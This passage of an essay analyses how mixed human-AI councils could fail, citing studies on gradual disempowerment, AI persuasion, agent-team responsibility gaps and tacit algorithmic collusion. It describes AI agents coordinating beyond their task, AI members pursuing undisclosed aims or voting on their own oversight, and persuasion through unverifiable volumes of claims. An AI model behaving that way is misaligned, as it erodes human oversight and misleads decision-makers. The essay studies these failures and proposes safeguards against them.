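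The difficult case is an emergency in which nobody can reach the human members. The charter could let the AI members declare an emergency themselves, but allow them to use only measures that people had approved in advance, and only until three humans could meet. But an attacker who wanted the AI members to have those powers, perhaps after compromising their operator, would only need to cut off the humans' telephones. The charter should therefore require confirmation that the humans can't be reached, and it should come from a source that neither the AI members nor their operator controls, such as a duty officer who goes to the humans' homes.

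## How would such a body be expected to fail?

A charter can set an end date for an emergency and anticipate deadlock, errors that several models share, and capture by an operator. Other failures build up through ordinary business or the members' own tactics, often without anyone breaking a rule. Real authority may shift gradually to the AI members. They may also coordinate against the body's purpose or persuade the humans by means other than good reasons. Responsibility may fall on nobody or on the wrong person, and people may stop accepting the body's decisions.

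No joint body is known to have failed in any of these ways. The evidence comes from experiments on persuasion, tests of teams of only AI agents, a few public controversies over automated decisions, and argument.

### Authority drifts while the rules stay the same

Suppose the AI members of the nine-seat council begin to write its papers because they work faster than the human members. The human members find few mistakes, so they read less closely, and the council stops paying the staff who used to prepare papers. A human who doubts a proposal must then build the case against it alone. Fewer humans object, and new members learn the job from colleagues who rarely challenge a proposal. After some years the humans still have five of the nine votes but use them mostly to confirm what the AI members have worked out.

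Human members can lose influence gradually, through steps that are each a reasonable response to the one before. In Aghion and Tirole's model of formal and real authority, if the AI members understand 90% of proposals and the share the humans understand falls from 50% to 10%, the share of cases the AI members decide in effect rises from 45% to 81%.

Researchers have measured parts of this process. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, testers became less likely to refuse a dangerous request as a session went on. Skills can also fade. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on doctors at four Polish centres. Before the centres introduced an AI system for colonoscopy, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it. The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes at the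 centres may explain some of the fall.

*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about whole societies. People influence the economy, culture and the state partly through explicit controls such as voting, and partly because these systems need human work. A government that depends on taxpayers and soldiers has a reason to keep them content. If AI systems do the work instead, the government has less reason to keep people content or to protect their right to vote it out. Losing influence in one area can also speed up its loss in another. On this argument, making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough, because the pressure comes from competition between institutions and not from a hostile machine.

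*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, raises several objections to the argument. One is that owners of capital would receive the income that AI systems generate and could use it to protect their interests. The leaders of states and AI companies could also ask truthful AI assistants whether they were about to lose control. According to the notes, the argument is therefore convincing only if the AI systems are misaligned, or if a few people end up holding power instead of none. The notes include a guess that a future in which every human loses power despite the technical problem of alignment being solved is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

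Defenders of the argument reply that AI systems will often serve an institution rather than the people nominally in charge of it. British officials collect taxes in the King's name, but the King does not decide how much they collect or how the government spends it. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, made the same comparison in an interview with Robert Wiblin, saying that kings who once had absolute power became figureheads with very little freedom to act. But English kings lost much of their power in open conflict rather than gradually. Charles I was executed after losing a civil war, and Parliament replaced James II.

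Jedlička (2026) argues more generally in *Why do we need social singularity?* that scenarios in which humans gradually lose influence include feedback that speeds up the loss but leave out feedback that slows it, such as public resistance. People interpret what is happening to them and organise against it, so a long decline without serious opposition would be historically unusual.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also objects that a slow problem leaves time to respond. This is more convincing for a council than for a society, since a parliament can compare one council with others and dissolve it. But someone has to notice that authority is drifting, and the drift removes the people who could notice it. The paper also argues that handing decisions to well-aligned AI systems could be a good outcome, because humans are often selfish and incompetent. That may be true, but a council that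 wants to hand over a decision can vote to do so, set a limit and later compare the results. When authority drifts, nobody chooses the handover or sets a date to review it.

A fall in the share of deliberately flawed proposals that the human members catch would be a better warning sign than a record of agreement, which proves little. An outside auditor could plant a few such proposals each year, withdraw them before they took effect, and publish the results. To slow the drift, the charter could require human staff to prepare one paper in ten without AI help, on a topic chosen by lot. These papers would probably take longer and sometimes be worse, but they would keep the staff in practice and show what the AI members' papers leave out. Automatically suspending the AI members' votes whenever the catch rate fell would be unwise, because human members could then gain power by deliberately missing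 the planted flaws.

### AI members coordinate against the body's purpose

Törnberg recounts that in July 2026, AI agents meant to work in isolation during OpenAI evaluations coordinated with one another and pursued goals beyond their task.

The danger is smaller in a council than in those evaluations in some respects. A council has a handful of AI members, not more than a thousand, and they act mainly by voting, so people can read everything they submit. But the danger is greater in other respects, because the members hold formal authority and are supposed to talk to one another, so communication is not a sign that anything is wrong. Four AI members that agree on an aim and persuade one human have a lawful majority, just as a coalition of human politicians would. Whether this is a failure depends on the aim, which they may not disclose.

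AI members can push a body toward the same bad decisions without conspiring or even exchanging messages. Suppose the council assesses its AI members each year by how many of its decisions survive a legal challenge. All four then score better if the council avoids any decision that somebody might contest. Each votes to postpone difficult questions, sees the others doing the same, and has no reason to stop. The council keeps an excellent legal record, but patients wait years for a new clinic because the council keeps postponing the decision.

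This kind of silent coordination has appeared in simulated markets. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that simple pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level even though they could not communicate. If one program cut its price, the others cut theirs for a while and then returned to the higher price. Copies of one language model may find it easier to coordinate, because each is likely to respond to the same papers in the same way. However, the simulation shows only that coordination without communication is possible, because a market rewards it much more directly than most councils would.

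An auditor could test for coordination by giving spare copies of the AI members the same proposals and having each copy vote alone. If the isolated copies all agree on 70% of proposals and the seated members all agree on 90%, something about sitting together accounts for the difference. Honest argument could explain it, so the auditor should also compare the gap across subjects. A gap that is much larger on votes about the AI members' own seats, scores or monitoring would be more worrying than a gap that is the same on every subject.

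The charter could bar AI members from voting on those matters and let them communicate only in discussions that the council records. But a conflict-of-interest rule covers only interests that somebody foresaw. It would not have covered the postponed clinic, because that looks like a health question. The council would also have to change how it scores its AI members, for example by counting the harm that delays cause.

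### Persuasion without good reasons

If an AI member shows that a colleague's figures are wrong and the colleague changes their mind, the council is working as it should. Persuasion is a failure when an argument succeeds because it is false or because it contains more claims than anyone can check before the vote.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), almost 77,000 British adults talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to change their opinion on a political issue. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points more than in a control group, and models told to provide facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. For one model, GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later.

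The results also suggest that the number of checkable claims a model made mattered more than what it knew about the listener. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, while knowing personal details added less than one point in total. But the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so people were evidently swayed by the amount of evidence without being able to judge its quality.

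AI systems persuade better than skilled humans in written conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of people who argued for the same positions. The elite debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | How much further the AI system moved opinions |
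|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 8.2 points |
| Best performers from a tournament of 1,154 people | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters, after coaching with the AI system | 4.1 points |
| The same coached debaters, against an AI system held to human speed and length | 0.0 points |

The last row is the most useful for a council. The debaters typically wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds, while the AI system wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited it to about 51 words and 92 seconds, its lead disappeared, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points.

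It is unclear how far these effects carry over to repeated deliberation among experts, because no known experiment has tested this. The participants were members of the public who had text conversations, typically about 15 minutes long, and nothing depended on their answers. Council members, by contrast, know their subject, hear the other side, have time to check claims, and remember who has misled them before. Knowledge helped only a little in the experiment. The AI system's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. Repeated deliberation could make members either harder or easier to mislead, since they will be less suspicious of a false claim from an AI member that has been accurate for years.

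A vote is also an action, and opinions don't reliably predict actions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that AI systems could get people to sign real petitions and give money to charity. But the effects on attitudes did not predict those on behaviour, so nobody can convert a ten-point shift in attitudes into a number of votes.

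A council cannot rely on a model to refuse when it is told to argue for one side. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment on immigration and the minimum wage in which four chatbots agreed to argue for the assigned side in every conversation. Arguing for a side is normal on a council, but an operator could also have its model argue for the operator's own contracts.

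Even modest persuasion could matter on the nine-seat council, where the AI bloc needs only one human vote. Suppose each of the five humans independently has a 10% chance of supporting a proposal that the bloc favours. The proposal then passes 41% of the time. If persuasion raises each person's chance to 15%, it passes 56% of the time. If the proposal needed three human votes, the same persuasion would raise its chance of passing from about 1% to about 3%.

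A council that votes before and after discussion can watch for this failure by counting how often humans move towards the AI members' positions and how often AI members move towards the humans'. It could also check a random sample of the AI members' factual claims. Movement towards the AI members is harmless if the claims are true, but alarming if people move most on the proposals where those claims contain the most errors.

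The experiments suggest two rules that would be fairly easy to adopt. In the 2025 study, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, so AI members could submit their evidence in writing and not lobby human members in private. In debate, the council could limit their contributions to human length and speed. Both rules would also slow down good arguments. Circulating the full evidence a week before the meeting would partly offset this, if members read it.

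### Nobody takes responsibility, or the wrong person does

People are less likely to act when others could act instead, a tendency psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. In a 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, participants heard what seemed to be another student having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% reported it before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening.

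Something similar happens in teams of AI agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with teams of nine agents running on the same model, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. Both were asked to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose between the two.

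The teams' software caught fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's did. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, about 35 points for two other models, and five points or less for the remaining two. On another task, a news recommender that had to balance readership against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A model's results on one task, or when working alone, are therefore a poor guide to how a team of its copies will behave.

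The researchers then had another model read the agents' records. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software, to discover that it would harm patients, and to try to repair it when they did. These three differences accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but less on the news task. Staying within one's assignment is usually good behaviour in an AI agent, but here it meant that no agent took responsibility for the software as a whole.

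Some remedies did not reliably work, including a group chat and peer review among the agents, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work and to make one agent the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the software. On a third task, writing consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead had a similar effect for the model with the clearest gap.

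All the agents were Claude models, and no human took part. A mixed council might do better, because humans may ask questions that the models do not. It might also do worse, if the humans assume that the AI members have checked the figures and the AI members leave everything outside their assignments to the humans. When the hospital council considers closing its maternity ward, one AI member might estimate survival rates, another travel times, and a human the savings. All three estimates could be right even though nobody had asked what happens when snow closes the road.

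As with the safety lead, the council could name one member for each proposal to answer for its overall effect. That member would need the authority to send the proposal back once. To check whether responsibility is spreading too thin, an auditor could search the members' notes for problems that somebody noticed before a vote but nobody raised. A rising number would be a warning even if none had yet caused harm.

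The opposite mistake, common after harm has occurred, is to put too much of the blame on one person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Elish argued in 2019 that a human with little control over an automated system can similarly absorb the moral and legal responsibility, protecting the technology and its makers. One of her cases is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly an aircraft that normally flew itself. They made serious mistakes, but much of the press coverage discussed these separately from the automation that had left the pilots so unprepared.

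Criminal law can have the same effect. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, and the person behind the wheel later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had been looking at her phone, so she deserved some of the blame. But Uber had given one person the job of watching a machine that rarely needed help, and had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving.

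On the nine-seat council, the human who gives the AI bloc its fifth vote is the member most likely to be blamed for more than they controlled. That member is the only one in the majority whom the public can question, dismiss or sue, although somebody else built and runs the system that cast the other four votes. Members who foresee this may vote no to protect themselves, and capable people may decline the job. The charter could make the operator answer for the AI members' votes and hold human members responsible only for what they could reasonably have known and changed. The council could track the problem by comparing the people named in each complaint with the people who controlled the decision.

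### People stop accepting the decisions

A body can follow its own rules and still lose the cooperation it needs. Some decisions go against people who cannot understand the reasons for them and have nobody to vote out. If this happens often enough, staff carry out decisions slowly or not at all, human members resign, and politicians gain by attacking the body. It may then have little practical effect, even with its full legal authority.

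Such a body might fail because the public refuses to accept its decisions. Something close to this happened in England in 2020, when the pandemic cancelled school exams and the regulator, Ofqual, used a statistical model to set A-level grades, which decide most university places. About 39% of the grades were lower than the ones teachers had proposed. Pupils protested, and four days after the results came out the government abandoned the model's grades. Ofqual had tried to keep standards in line with earlier years, but that meant little to a pupil who had lost a place because of how previous pupils at the same school had done. The protesters had a point about fairness, so they were not just hostile to a machine. The model was also only a formula that could not explain its grades or hear a pupil's case, whereas an AI member might be able to do both.

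People can also judge automated decisions more harshly than human ones. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found in 2015 that people became less willing to rely on a forecasting algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when they had also seen it outperform a human. People may trust a system until they see it fail, which would explain why they defer to AI advice in other experiments. In a later study, the same researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. A limited right to change decisions may therefore make people considerably more willing to accept them.

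Jedlička points out that people act on their beliefs about AI, whether or not those beliefs are correct. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Similarly, if hospital staff believed that the council ignored them, they might stop reporting problems to it, and its decisions would get worse. Jedlička expects this kind of conflict to change how societies adopt AI, but the argument rests on historical comparison and cannot show how likely any one body is to face it.

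The human members can also withdraw their acceptance by staying away. On the nine-seat council, if all five humans leave, the four AI members are one vote short of passing anything. If the council instead had four humans and five AI members, the AI members could pass decisions alone. Requiring at least three humans to be present would prevent that. But on the council with five humans, this rule would let any three of them stop every decision by leaving, which would in effect give a majority of the humans a veto. Politicians have used attendance rules this way. In August 2025, Democrats in the Texas House of Representatives left the state to block a vote on new congressional districts. They stayed away for about two weeks, and the House passed the plan after they returned.

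Attendance, resignations, appeals and the time staff take to carry out decisions are easy to count. A survey should concentrate on people who lost and ask whether they thought anyone had heard their case, because the answers of people who got what they wanted reveal little about whether a body can survive an unpopular decision. Among rules that might help, the strongest case is for allowing appeals to people outside the body who can change the result. The public will notice if those people almost never change anything.

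### Which failures have the best evidence, and would a veto prevent them?

This ranking reflects the evidence that each failure could occur on a joint body, not how much harm it would do. The last column assumes a majority veto.

| Rank | Failure | Best evidence | Would a veto prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Persuasion | Large randomised experiments in which AI systems persuaded people | Partly |
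| 2 | Diffused responsibility and misplaced blame | Controlled tests of AI teams, experiments on people, and accident cases | No |
| 3 | Drift of authority | Falling vigilance and skill in single tasks | No |
| 4 | Loss of acceptance | A few public controversies and experiments on forecasting | Partly |
| 5 | Coordination among AI members | One incident in a different setting, and simulated markets | Mostly, for decisions the humans oppose |

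Persuasion ranks first because the experiments are very large and involve humans and AI systems together, though not on a council. The evidence on responsibility is nearly as good, but it comes from groups made up only of humans or only of AI agents. Drift ranks third only in the narrow sense that members of a single body lose attention and skill. The claim that whole societies could lose control in this way is so far only an argument, and would rank last. The public controversies rank below the measured effects because they became well known as failures, while automated decisions that people quietly accept attract no attention.

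A veto held by a majority of the human members would help most against coordination among the AI members, the failure with the weakest evidence. The AI members could no longer impose a plan with the help of one human, although they could still slant the briefing papers or, if their votes were also necessary, block proposals together. Persuasion would also be harder, because they would have to win over three humans instead of one. The veto would not make a bad decision popular, but it would give an angry public someone to appeal to.

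A veto does not stop authority from drifting away from the humans, because it drifts when people stop using the powers they have. A veto could also make the problem of responsibility worse. Each human might leave it to the others to object, and after an accident the public could fairly ask why none of them had. The veto would mainly add to their share of the blame unless they also had the time, staff and information to find the mistake.
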